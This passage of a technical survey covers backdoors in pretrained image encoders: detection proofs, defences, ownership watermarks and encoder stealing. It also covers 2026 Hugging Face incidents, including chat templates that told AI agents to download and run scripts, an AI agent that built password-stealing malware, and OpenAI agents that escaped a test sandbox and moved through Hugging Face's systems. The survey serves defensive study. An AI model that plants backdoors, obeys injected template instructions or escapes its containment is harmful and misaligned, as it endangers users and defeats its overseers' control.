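None of these proofs shows that an encoder released as ordinary weights can contain a backdoor like BadEncoder's that no scanner can detect, or that a reliable scanner exists.

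Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker can only poison labelled data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs as the attacker used can learn to recognise the trigger. The defender reruns the attacker's training procedure, which must be able to learn the trigger from such examples, because otherwise the attack would have failed. The proof does not cover suppliers who write a backdoor into the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the defender has triggered examples, which someone who has just downloaded an encoder does not have.

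### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence could remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without checking for germs first.

Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and that the supplier's model F is right on 99% of random inputs. The attacker has corrupted its answer on a particular input x. A user can pick a random u and compute

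F(x + u) − F(u)

which equals the correct answer for x if both terms are right. If x + u and u each look like ordinary random inputs, both terms are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the median makes an error very unlikely. The attacker's corrupted answer does no harm because the user never submits x itself.

Randomized smoothing, an older method, averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of x. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. A malicious supplier can also corrupt the outputs for all inputs near x, whereas the newer method queries the model across the entire range of ordinary inputs.

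The newer method needs only query access, so customers of an encoder service could use it if it worked for images. However, the proofs require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognising a truck from pixels meets this requirement, and adding two photographs does not produce an ordinary photograph. Encoders raise a further difficulty because an embedding has no correct value apart from what some encoder assigns to it.

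A more general result suggests that no such method can work for every kind of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

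### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence proves that no patch below a certain size can change a classifier's answer for a given picture. PatchGuard does this with a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. It then combines the features in a way that limits how much those few can affect the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the defence can prove that the answer is correct and that no such patch can change it.

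Jia and colleagues tested PatchGuard on classifiers built on BadEncoder's encoders:

| Task | ASR without PatchGuard | ASR with PatchGuard | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.64% | 56.34% | 0% |
| SVHN | 99.14% | 59.89% | 0% |
| STL10 | 99.73% | 46.46% | 0% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so a figure of 0% means that PatchGuard could not guarantee any correct answers, though some may still have been correct. The attack success rate still fell by 39 to 53 percentage points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible patch on each image separately, while a backdoor uses the same patch on every image.

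The lower success rates don't prove that PatchGuard restored the correct answers, because a triggered picture of a horse that the classifier now calls a ship counts as a failed attack but is still an error. Jia and colleagues do not report accuracy with PatchGuard on triggered or clean pictures, so its practical value here is unclear, but it was not a sufficient defense because the classifier still assigned about half of the triggered pictures to the target class.

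Patch certificates also do not protect against TransTroj, BadVision or INACTIVE, because these attacks use faint triggers that cover the whole image. In a vision transformer, every part of the image can influence every output, so a user could not simply add this kind of defence to most current encoders.

### The Platonic Defense's guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two propositions about the energy, the Platonic Defense's measure of disagreement between encoders. Both compare matched embeddings, which come from the same picture, with mismatched ones, where the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different, randomly chosen picture.

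Let g be the energy gap, meaning the average energy of mismatched embeddings minus that of matched ones. For an ideal energy function,

g ≥ I(suspect embedding; trusted embeddings)

where I is mutual information, so the more the encoders share, the larger the gap must be.

The other proposition turns this gap between averages into a limit on errors for single pictures. Let k measure the spread of the energies, in the sense that extreme values are no more likely than the formula for a bell curve with standard deviation k allows. If the alarm threshold is halfway between the two averages, the chance of missing a mismatch is at most

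exp(−g²/8k²)

and the chance of a false alarm has the same limit. If g = 4k, the limit is exp(−2), or about 0.135. If g = 8k, it is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. Doubling the gap therefore reduces the limit by a factor of about 400.

It is hard to show that k is small enough. Chen and colleagues note that the condition on the spread holds automatically if the energy lies between two fixed values, with k equal to half the distance between them. But g cannot exceed that distance, so it is at most 2k. With this k, the limit can never fall below exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, which is worse than a coin flip. The energy in their detector lies in a fixed range because it is a scaled average of cosine similarities. A useful guarantee would need evidence that the energies cluster much more tightly than that range requires.

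Even a small k would not guarantee protection against backdoors, because the propositions cover embeddings paired at random with other pictures' references, and triggered pictures may behave differently. Most random pairs show very different things, such as a horse and a teapot. An attacker who wants a stop sign to pass for a yield sign needs a much smaller mismatch, which may produce a much lower energy. The attacker can also try many triggers and keep one that raises no alarm. The experimental results therefore support the defence against known attacks more strongly than the propositions support it against new ones.

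## What has been observed on model hubs and encoder services

Laboratory attacks and proofs do not show whether anyone has released a malicious encoder to real users. How thoroughly anyone can check depends on whether the encoder comes from a model hub or an encoder service.

Anyone can download a model from a hub, scan its weights, compare them with another copy and keep using the same version for years. Users of an encoder service receive only embeddings, so outsiders have no file to examine, and the supplier can replace the model overnight or run a different one for each customer. The relevant incidents that security researchers reported in 2026 all took place on hubs, mostly on Hugging Face.

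### Malicious repositories on Hugging Face

The broadest survey is *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), from the security site Malspark. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000. By the next day, the five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All of them held GGUF files, a format people use to run language models on their own computers.

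Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. The program was a remote access trojan, which gives someone else control of the computer. The models' chat templates, the small scripts that turn a conversation into text for the model, were harmless at first. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced them with templates that instructed the model to open every reply with a line of PowerShell. Pasting that line into a terminal would extract the program and start it.

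The other three models, from an account called timdedid, used only the template. When a message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a hidden instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the phrase was "What is", which is so common that the attack would have triggered very often.

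By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its checksum matched that of the malicious file. Checksums are good for finding further copies of a file that somebody has already identified as malicious.

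Düzgün's count covers what was online on one day, and Hugging Face had already removed larger campaigns. In October, the company Pluto Security reported that seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories, most of them disguised as small Qwen2 test models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports more than 32,000 downloads in total. Of these, 28,412 were of a single repository, which contained no real model but had a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. After Hugging Face deleted the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

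In November the security company JFrog described a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a fake Llama model whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, which let JFrog identify the agent. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

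Two smaller reports fit the same pattern. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another fake Qwen2 model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied OpenAI's page for the Privacy Filter model almost word for word.

| Reported in 2026 | Disguise | Where the malicious part was | Downloads |
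|---|---|---|---|
| March | A Qwen2 model | A pickle file of 10.2 KB | 108 |
| May (HiddenLayer) | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | A Python loading script | Over 200,000 |
| October (Pluto Security) | Small Qwen2 models | Python code | Over 32,000 |
| November (JFrog) | Llama and Mistral models | Python code, pickle files and a chat template | Not reported |
| November (Malspark) | "Uncensored" language models | Chat templates and bytes after the weights | 2,428 |

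Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. Many of these attacks required a further step from the user, such as running a script or allowing the repository's code to execute, and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly.

### Whether anyone altered the weights

None of these attacks, as reported, relies on altered weights. Three of the five cases included at least one repository with no real weights. The Mir2k and timdedid models contained working networks, but Düzgün's cleaning tool removes the malicious parts without changing the weights. HiddenLayer traces the harm to a single script. None of the named models was offered as a stand-alone image encoder either, so none of these is a confirmed case of a backdoored encoder.

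Someone had openly changed the weights of at least one Malspark model. Its name includes "abliterated", a term for models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on the hub in July with tags of this kind. People there routinely republish edited copies of other organisations' models, so a third party who did the same with a backdoored encoder wouldn't attract attention for it.

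The scans behind these reports could not have found such an encoder. A file scanner can search for instructions that run when the file opens, suspicious Python, odd text in a template, and bytes that belong to no block of weights. If the ResNet18 that Jia and colleagues altered with BadEncoder were saved in a format that stores only weights, it would differ from the clean version only in the values of about 11 million numbers, none of which is suspicious by itself. The figure of one repository in 650,000 therefore can't be used to estimate how many encoders have backdoors. That would require running a weight scanner such as DECREE across a hub, and DECREE raises false alarms and misses some backdoors.

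File scanners also miss much of the hidden code they could in principle find. Hugging Face runs scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and neither flagged the most popular fake Qwen2. The scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file types, but the hidden code was new Python. In the March case, every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

Luck and attackers' carelessness helped with some of these discoveries. Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account, and JFrog's agent exposed itself. A backdoored encoder leaves investigators far less evidence, because it opens no network connection, starts no process and steals no password. Its one symptom is a wrong answer about a marked picture, which most users would take for an ordinary mistake. The lack of a confirmed case here is therefore weak evidence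 that none exists.

There is some reason to expect fewer backdoored encoders than miners and trojans. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted money or passwords quickly. Pluto Security estimates that the miner's main wallet received about $5,000. A backdoored encoder is useful to an attacker only if someone builds a system on it and the attacker can then show that system a marked picture. That would suit a patient attacker with a particular victim in mind, the kind that a survey of public repositories is least likely to find.

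### The intrusion of July 2026

An intruder inside a hub might be able to replace the files of publishers whom users already trust, and so would not need to persuade anyone to download an unfamiliar copy. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder, an autonomous system of AI agents, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

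OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own. Two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI calls the behaviour unintended.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, and verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The assurance about models is weaker, because a thorough check would compare each file with a checksum recorded before the intrusion and stored out of the intruder's reach, and Hugging Face did not report doing this. Still, the agents were trying to complete a test, and planting backdoors in strangers' image encoders would not have helped them. The incident is better evidence that a hub can be breached than that anyone has used a breach to plant such backdoors.

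### What each safeguard covers

Many older models come as pickle files, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone opens it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only blocks of numbers and a description of them. Its loader also rejects a file if the declared blocks do not fill it exactly, which rules out Mir2k's trick of adding a program at the end. By default, recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, restrict what a pickle file can do.

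A model repository can be unsafe even if its weight file is safe, because some models need their own Python code, which the user allows to run through the `trust_remote_code` setting. The fake Qwen2 models Pluto Security reported in October depended on that setting. The models JFrog described in November also used it, along with malicious pickle files and a chat template. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice of running a model's own code on a large scale and treats it as a critical security concern for model-sharing sites.

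Leaving the setting off did not always protect users. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw in Transformers, the hub's main software library, that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had forbidden it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three more in Diffusers, a related library. In one, the library requested the model's files twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first response, so an attacker could swap in a malicious configuration between the two requests. An attacker who briefly published the malicious version in a popular repository and then restored the good one would catch some users by chance. Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in May.

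Fixing the version means asking the hub for one exact state of a repository instead of the latest. This should defeat the timing trick, since both requests then return the same file. It would also have partly protected users against Mir2k. Anyone who had fixed the version before 26 November would have kept the harmless template, and the trojan would have stayed on the disk with nothing to start it. Fixing the version does not remove a backdoor that was already in the encoder when the user chose that version.

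A publisher can also sign the weights digitally, so that anyone with the publisher's public key can confirm that the file has not changed since. If an intruder replaced the weights on a hub, the signature would no longer match, and even a user downloading them for the first time could detect the change. An impostor can sign files too, so the user also needs to know whose key it is. Publisher verification, in which the hub confirms that an account belongs to the organisation it names, helps against impostors and would have helped anyone who mistook "Open-OSS" for OpenAI.

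| Safeguard | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code inside the weight file | Code elsewhere in the repository, altered weights |
| Refusing the repository's own code | Malicious Python | Flaws in the loading library, altered weights |
| Fixed version | Changes after the user's choice | Anything already in that version |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the publisher's key | A dishonest publisher |
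| Publisher verification | Impersonation | A dishonest publisher |

Jia and colleagues considered two attackers. Signatures and publisher verification work well against a third party who republishes an altered CLIP, because they lead the user back to OpenAI's own file. But if the original trainer plants the backdoor before release, the signature will be valid and the publisher genuine, and no measure in the table works.

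Converting a model to another format or to lower-precision weights changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer applies. Converted copies make up a sizeable share of Hugging Face's downloads, and their users have to trust whoever did the conversion. Users can avoid this by downloading the signed original and converting it themselves.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A supplier can also leave the weights alone and put the backdoor in the architecture, the list of operations that the network performs. Suppose an honest encoder turns the picture x into the embedding z. The supplier adds a small branch that computes m(x), which is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and changes the output to

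z + m(x) · v

where v is a fixed list of numbers. If v is large and points towards the embedding of a stop sign, triggered pictures will get nearly that embedding. For every other picture the output is exactly what it was before, so there is not even the small loss of accuracy that BadEncoder sometimes causes.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove this backdoor, because the branch can consist of fixed operations with no trainable weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a backdoor can survive even when the user discards the supplier's weights and retrains from scratch. The attacker loses some control after complete retraining, because the direction v no longer corresponds to "stop sign" or anything else the attacker could have foreseen. The trigger would then tend to cause an arbitrary answer, much as in NeuBA.

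*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026) applies the idea to current vision-language models. Like the hub incidents, this attack requires the user's computer to run something the supplier wrote. A standard encoder doesn't require this, because the user's own library already contains the operations of a ResNet or a vision transformer, and the repository only has to provide weights and a short configuration file. A user who refuses custom code and loads the weights into the library's own version of the network therefore doesn't load the attack's extra branch.

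Someone who reads the code carefully could find the branch, though they could not find altered weights this way. A malware scanner would probably miss the branch, because it looks for code that opens connections or reads passwords, and the branch only does arithmetic on an image, like the rest of the network.

### What customers of a service can check

The supplier of an encoder service doesn't need BadEncoder to plant a backdoor. The server can run an ordinary program that checks each picture for the trigger, returns a stop sign's embedding when the trigger is present, and otherwise passes the picture to a clean encoder. This takes a few lines of code and no training. The encoder's weights could pass every scanner because the backdoor is in the server's code.

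A supplier that runs an encoder service can also choose its target later than one that releases an encoder on a hub and has to guess what users will build. The service receives its customers' images, and a stream of road signs from a car company strongly suggests the task. The supplier can wait until the customer has trained a classifier, then pick a target class and switch the backdoor on. If the supplier does this by altering weights, BadEncoder's terms L1 and L2 become essential, because the customer's classifier was trained on the old embeddings and will fail if they change. The supplier can also switch the backdoor off during an audit.

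Customers can at least watch for changes by sending the same hundred pictures every week and comparing the embeddings with stored ones. An ordinary replacement of the model would show up at once. An altered copy might too, because L2 keeps clean embeddings close to their old values but not identical. However, a small shift could also come from a harmless update or different hardware, and the program with the separate trigger check would cause no shift. Customers have to trust the supplier about the version number in the service's documentation, because they can't verify it as they could a checksum.

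The incidents on Hugging Face provide no information about encoder services. An outside researcher can download and search all three million repositories on the hub, but to find a backdoor in a service, they would have to guess the trigger or obtain evidence from inside the company.

### Stealing an encoder through its interface

Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent third parties from making altered copies. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, showed that a customer can build a close imitation of an encoder from the embeddings it returns. The method resembles distillation, with the teacher on somebody else's server. Let f be the service's encoder and g the thief's, and let d be a distance between embeddings. The thief sends unlabelled pictures to the service, stores the answers and trains g to minimise

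(average over x of d(f(x), g(x))) + λ · (average over x of d(f(x), g(A(x))))

where A(x) is a randomly altered version of x, cropped or recoloured for example, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

The second term reduces the number of embeddings a thief has to buy. A well-trained encoder gives an altered picture A(x) nearly the same embedding as the original x, so the thief can reuse the stored embedding of x instead of paying the service to embed every altered version. With 50,000 pictures and 100 passes through them, the thief pays for 50,000 embeddings instead of up to five million.

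The attack worked on encoders from Google and OpenAI and on Clarifai's commercial embedding service. Classifiers built on the copies were about as accurate as those built on the originals, and copying took far less data and computation than pretraining. Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that distort the embeddings before the customer receives them, and found them insufficient. Owners who cannot prevent theft can use watermarks to try to prove it afterwards.

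A thief who has g can run BadEncoder on it and publish the result as a free substitute for the paid service. Because g imitates the service's embeddings, some customers could use the substitute with their existing classifiers. In principle, the thief could also copy the encoder and plant the backdoor in a single training run, since BadEncoder's L1 and L2 use only the clean encoder's outputs, which the service sells. Jia and colleagues always started from the clean weights, so their experiments don't show how well this would work.

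A backdoor in the service's encoder would probably not pass to a stolen copy if the thief's images lack the trigger. In Han and colleagues' tests, distillation on clean images removed most of BadEncoder's backdoor but was much less effective against BLTO.

### Finding out which encoder a product uses

Companies rarely announce which encoder their product is built on, but outsiders can sometimes work it out. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can submit pictures to a finished product and has a list of public encoders the product might use. For each candidate h, the attacker picks a reference picture r and searches for other pictures x with h(x) close to h(r). These usually look nothing like r. The attacker submits them and compares the product's answers with its answer for r.

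If the product is built on h, its classifier receives almost the same embedding for x as for r and will nearly always give the same answer for both. If it is built on a different encoder, the embeddings should not be especially similar, and the answers should agree about as often as chance, or around one time in ten for a product with ten equally common classes. The attacker repeats this test for every encoder on the list and looks for one with a far higher rate of agreement than the others. If there isn't one, the product probably uses an encoder that is not on the list.

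An attacker who has planted a backdoor has a quicker way to check whether a product uses their encoder. They can submit a few unrelated pictures with the trigger, and if all of them get the same unlikely answer, the product probably does. Inferring which encoder a product uses is therefore more useful to an attacker who planted nothing. Once they know a product uses a particular public encoder, they can download that encoder and design misleading pictures on their own computer.

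The same method could help identify products built on a malicious encoder after a hub withdraws it, including products whose makers have forgotten where their encoder came from. But it might have trouble telling an altered copy from the clean original, because BadEncoder keeps the two nearly identical on ordinary pictures. In that case, investigators who had recovered the trigger could use the attacker's own test.

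## Backdoors used to prove ownership of an encoder

A company may plant a backdoor in its own encoder so that it can recognise stolen copies. A thief who builds a product on the encoder usually exposes only the product's outputs, so the owner cannot inspect the weights. Even if the owner could, fine-tuning might have changed all of them. Similar outputs are weak evidence of theft, because good encoders trained independently agree about most images.

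Outsiders can sometimes infer which encoder a product uses, but Lv and colleagues point out that showing two encoders share an origin does not establish who owns them, since a thief can run the same test. The owner therefore wants the encoder to give a response that no independent encoder would give and that only the owner knows how to produce. Such a planted response is called a watermark.

### SSLGuard's secret key

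*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) presented the first watermark for pretrained image encoders. The owner keeps a key with three parts: 100 private pictures with a trigger covering 35% of each, a random vector k of 256 numbers, and a small network G, the decoder, that turns an embedding into a vector of the same length as k. For a key picture x and the marked encoder f′, G(f′(x)) should point in nearly the same direction as k, while any other encoder should give an unrelated direction.

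The owner starts from a clean encoder and makes two copies of the problem: one encoder to mark, and one that plays a thief. Each training step makes three adjustments in turn:

1. **The imitation thief.** The thief's encoder learns to reproduce the marked encoder's embeddings of ordinary, unlabelled pictures, as a real thief would do through a paid service.
2. **The trigger and the decoder.** Both change so that key pictures decode to k when they pass through the marked encoder or the thief's copy. With the clean encoder, the decoded vectors should be perpendicular to k. Ordinary pictures should also decode to something perpendicular to k, whichever encoder processes them.
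3. **The marked encoder.** Its weights change so that key pictures decode to k while ordinary pictures keep the embeddings that the clean encoder gives them.

A copy of the encoder made from pictures without the trigger would normally not respond to it, so SSLGuard includes the imitation thief. The second adjustment keeps changing the trigger until it works on a copy made without it.

To check a suspect encoder, the owner submits the 100 key pictures, decodes the embeddings and calculates the share of decoded outputs whose cosine similarity to k is above 0.5. The owner claims the encoder if this share, called the watermark rate, exceeds 0.5.

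Cong and colleagues watermarked three published ResNet-50 encoders, trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and two related methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL. They then copied each encoder in three ways, varying the copy's architecture and the images sent to the encoder.

| Encoder | Rate, clean | Rate, marked | Rate in three copies | Time to add the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 17.5 hours |
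| MoCo v2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.95 | 17.4 hours |
| BYOL | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | 10.7 hours |

Without the imitation thief, the rate in copies fell to 0 for all three encoders, so the mark's survival depends on it. But the real thieves closely resembled the imitation one. All three used unlabelled STL-10 photographs, as it did, and two used the same architecture. A thief who sent images of traffic signs or house numbers might get a copy without the mark, though the copy would probably also be a worse encoder.

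The mark did little harm to ordinary use. With SimCLR, accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points on any of four tasks. The times in the table are for a single A100 GPU, and checking a suspect encoder takes about two seconds. Cong and colleagues report that marking takes 8% to 29% as long as pretraining, but this overstates its share of the computation because pretraining ran on many processors at once. Pretraining BYOL took 72 hours on 32 older GPUs, or 2,304 GPU-hours. Marking it took 10.7 GPU-hours, less than half a percent of that.

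### The chance of a false match

Suppose an unmarked encoder's decoded vectors point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and k is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. The threshold of 0.5 is eight times that. The exact distribution of angles between random vectors gives a chance of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ that one key picture passes.

The 100 pictures share a trigger, so they might all pass or fail together, and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. However strongly the results are linked, the probability that more than half of the pictures pass is at most twice the probability that a single picture passes. An unmarked encoder would therefore pass with a probability of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

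This calculation assumes random directions, which is doubtful because the owner trained the decoder to output k. An unfamiliar encoder could produce embeddings that the decoder treats like marked ones. The zeros for clean encoders in the table don't rule this out, since the training explicitly pushed those three encoders away from k. A better test is to try each key on the other two marked encoders, which weren't used in its training. All six of these rates were 0, but six trials can't confirm a probability near 10⁻¹⁷, and an encoder trained in the same way as the owner's would be a harder test.

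### Checking a product that returns only labels

SSLGuard's decoder needs an embedding, which most products don't expose. Lv and colleagues designed SSL-WM to work using only a product's predictions. Unlike a BadEncoder-style watermark, it also doesn't require the owner to predict what task the thief will use the encoder for.

SSL-WM adds one term to the ordinary pretraining loss. This term makes the embeddings of all marked pictures similar, so a classifier tends to give them the same label. When Lv and colleagues tested a task, they left its pictures out of the set used to plant the mark. However, they had pretrained most of the image encoders on CIFAR-10, which was also one of the tasks.

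The owner then sends the product ordinary pictures from every class, followed by marked copies, and measures how varied the answers are. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in class i, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 3.32 bits when ten answers are equally common, about 1.1 when 85% of the answers fall in one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, and 0 when all the answers are the same. The owner measures H for several sets of clean pictures and for one marked set, then uses the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse to compute how far the marked set's H falls below the median. An index above 3 supports a claim of ownership.

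Across 22 combinations of encoder and task, including three text tasks, the index averaged 33.50 for marked encoders and was never below 3.67. The highest value for an unmarked encoder was 1.22. On a bell curve, a value would fall that far below the median about once in 740 tries, so an owner who checked 1,000 honest products could expect one or two false matches. A match is therefore enough to justify an investigation but is weak evidence on its own. A visible patch might also make an unmarked classifier's answers less varied, and then the once-in-740 figure would not apply.

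Lv and colleagues ran the same check on encoders marked with SSLGuard. The mark passed only on STL-10, with an index of 3.512. The index was −0.675 on CIFAR-10, −0.674 on CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes) and 0.305 on German traffic signs. SSL-WM scored between 47 and 89 on the four tasks. SSLGuard was not designed to work without embeddings, so the comparison mainly confirms that a product built on a stolen encoder hides this kind of mark.

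However, *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pictures with SSLGuard's mark have an average similarity of 0.99 to one another. If so, a classifier should give them all the same label. The results may disagree because SSLGuard trains its response only on the owner's private pictures, while Lv and colleagues put the mark on pictures from the product's task, but neither group tests this explanation.

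### Marks for CLIP and DINOv2

Newer work marks the large encoders that people download. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) assigns a random 32-bit message to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A small network inserts the message into an inner layer of CLIP or DINOv2, and another network learns to read it from the final embedding. Only the encoder's later layers change. In CLIP, inserting the message worked best at block 12, where the network's internal signals first become unusually large. Marks in the first eleven blocks tested were unreadable. The procedure took about 35 minutes on one GPU.

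*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) puts the message into the image's representation before it enters the encoder and trains the mark to survive random noise. The owner therefore no longer needs access to an inner layer, but still needs embeddings.

A message counts as recovered if at most five of its 32 bits are wrong. Random bits would pass this test about once in 18,000 attempts, so recovering hundreds of messages by chance is practically impossible. Chistyakova and Pautov derive thresholds from simulated copies and independent models. If an owner claims every encoder that returns at least 750 of the 1,000 messages as a copy, the estimated chance of missing a real copy is about one in a million. The chance that an independent model returns more than 600 is about one in 10,000.

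The independent models in the main comparison were CLIP and a variant of DINOv2 with a different architecture, and neither returned any messages. Ordinary DINOv2 would be a more demanding test, because the marked encoder began as a public copy of it and an honest competitor could have started from the same file.

*Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* (2023) describes how owners of CLIP-based services can also watermark their embeddings without changing CLIP's weights. They add a trained orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the embeddings but preserves the distances between them.

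### Removing a mark

ArmSSL is designed to add a mark that the owner can detect through a product using the encoder, but that a thief would struggle to find. It trains the encoder to make a marked picture's embedding perpendicular to the unmarked original's, and spreads the marked embeddings among the encoder's natural clusters. The owner submits pairs of pictures, with and without the mark, and tests whether the product's confidence scores differ by more than a set margin. Twenty pairs were enough in the tests, though Jiang and colleagues recommend 200.

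The table gives the strongest removal tests of each method on images. The ActiveMark and RandMark figures are the share of messages recovered from DINOv2.

| Mark | Full fine-tuning on a new task | Removing the smallest weights | Copying through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | Not tested | Rate mostly 1.0, lowest 0.50 | Rate of 0.90 to 1.00 |
| SSL-WM | Index of 21.5 to 480.5 | Fails at 90% removed | Not tested |
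| ArmSSL | Passes on all ten tasks | Fails at 99% removed in products, at 85% in an encoder service | Not tested |
| ActiveMark | 0.84 to 1.00 | 1.00 at 20% removed, 0.495 at 40% | Not tested |
| RandMark | 0.87 (classification), 0.75 (segmentation) | 1.00 at 40% removed | Not tested |

Fine-tuning erases many attackers' backdoors, but the ownership marks survive it. Lv and colleagues suspect that marked pictures activate much the same neurons as ordinary ones, so a thief can't damage the mark without damaging the encoder. Their pruning results fit this explanation, since removing 90% of the weights defeated SSL-WM but left an average accuracy of only 17.5%. In products built on a stolen encoder, ArmSSL failed only when accuracy had fallen to between 10% and 25%. When the thief sold embeddings instead, ArmSSL failed at accuracies of 41.25% on CIFAR-10 and 55.40% on Imagenette, which Jiang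 and colleagues still consider too low for the encoder to be useful.

The marks for large encoders have smaller margins. By the thresholds above, ActiveMark would fail to identify a copy with 40% of its weights removed, and RandMark is right at the threshold after fine-tuning for segmentation (labelling every pixel of a picture). SSLGuard's lowest rate, 0.50, does not exceed its own threshold either. Its only fine-tuning test trained pruned encoders to reproduce the marked encoder's embeddings, which would naturally restore the mark.

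Jiang and colleagues also considered a thief who knows the trigger, the marked pictures and the whole method. This thief removed ArmSSL's mark on traffic signs and house numbers, but accuracy fell by about 20%. On the other tasks the mark was barely detectable.

Ownership marks have been tested least against copying through queries, although a thief can do this without access to the weights. Cong and colleagues estimate that copying the BYOL encoder costs about $72, compared with $5,714 to train it. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that backdoor-type marks in ordinary neural networks and another kind of classifier disappeared from every copy trained on the original's answers. Those thieves received only labels, which reveal much less than embeddings. Still, the result agrees with what happened to SSLGuard without its imitation thief,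 and gives little reason to expect the other encoder marks to survive.

### Whether a user could tell a mark from an attack

SSLGuard, ArmSSL and BadEncoder all protect ordinary pictures with practically the same loss term, which keeps clean embeddings near their old values. They differ in what they do to pictures with the trigger:

| Method | Embedding of a triggered picture | Likely effect on a product |
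|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Matches a chosen reference image | The attacker's chosen answer |
| SSLGuard | Decodes to the secret vector | Not designed to produce any particular answer |
| SSL-WM | Matches other triggered pictures | The same answer each time, which nobody chose |
| ArmSSL | Perpendicular to the original's | Various wrong answers |

SSL-WM is a working backdoor without a target, much like NeuBA. Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers built on its encoders put more than 85% of marked pictures in one class on every task. A well-meaning owner may never use the backdoor, but anyone who learns the trigger can. Every ownership check also sends marked pictures to the suspected thief, and proving ownership in court could make the trigger public. Honest customers who built products on the same encoder would then be exposed to attack.

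Backdoor scanners flag these marks. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, DECREE, which looks for a small pattern that makes all embeddings alike, flagged all 64 encoders marked with SSLGuard and all 64 marked with SSL-WM, compared with one or two of 64 clean ones. MMBD flagged every classifier built on an SSL-WM encoder. Neural Cleanse found suspicious classes with three of Lv and colleagues' four encoders, but the patterns it reconstructed did not overlap with the real one, which is partly why Lv and colleagues described their mark as hard to detect. Detection is enough for a user deciding whether to trust an encoder, even though a thief would need the correct pattern to erase the mark.

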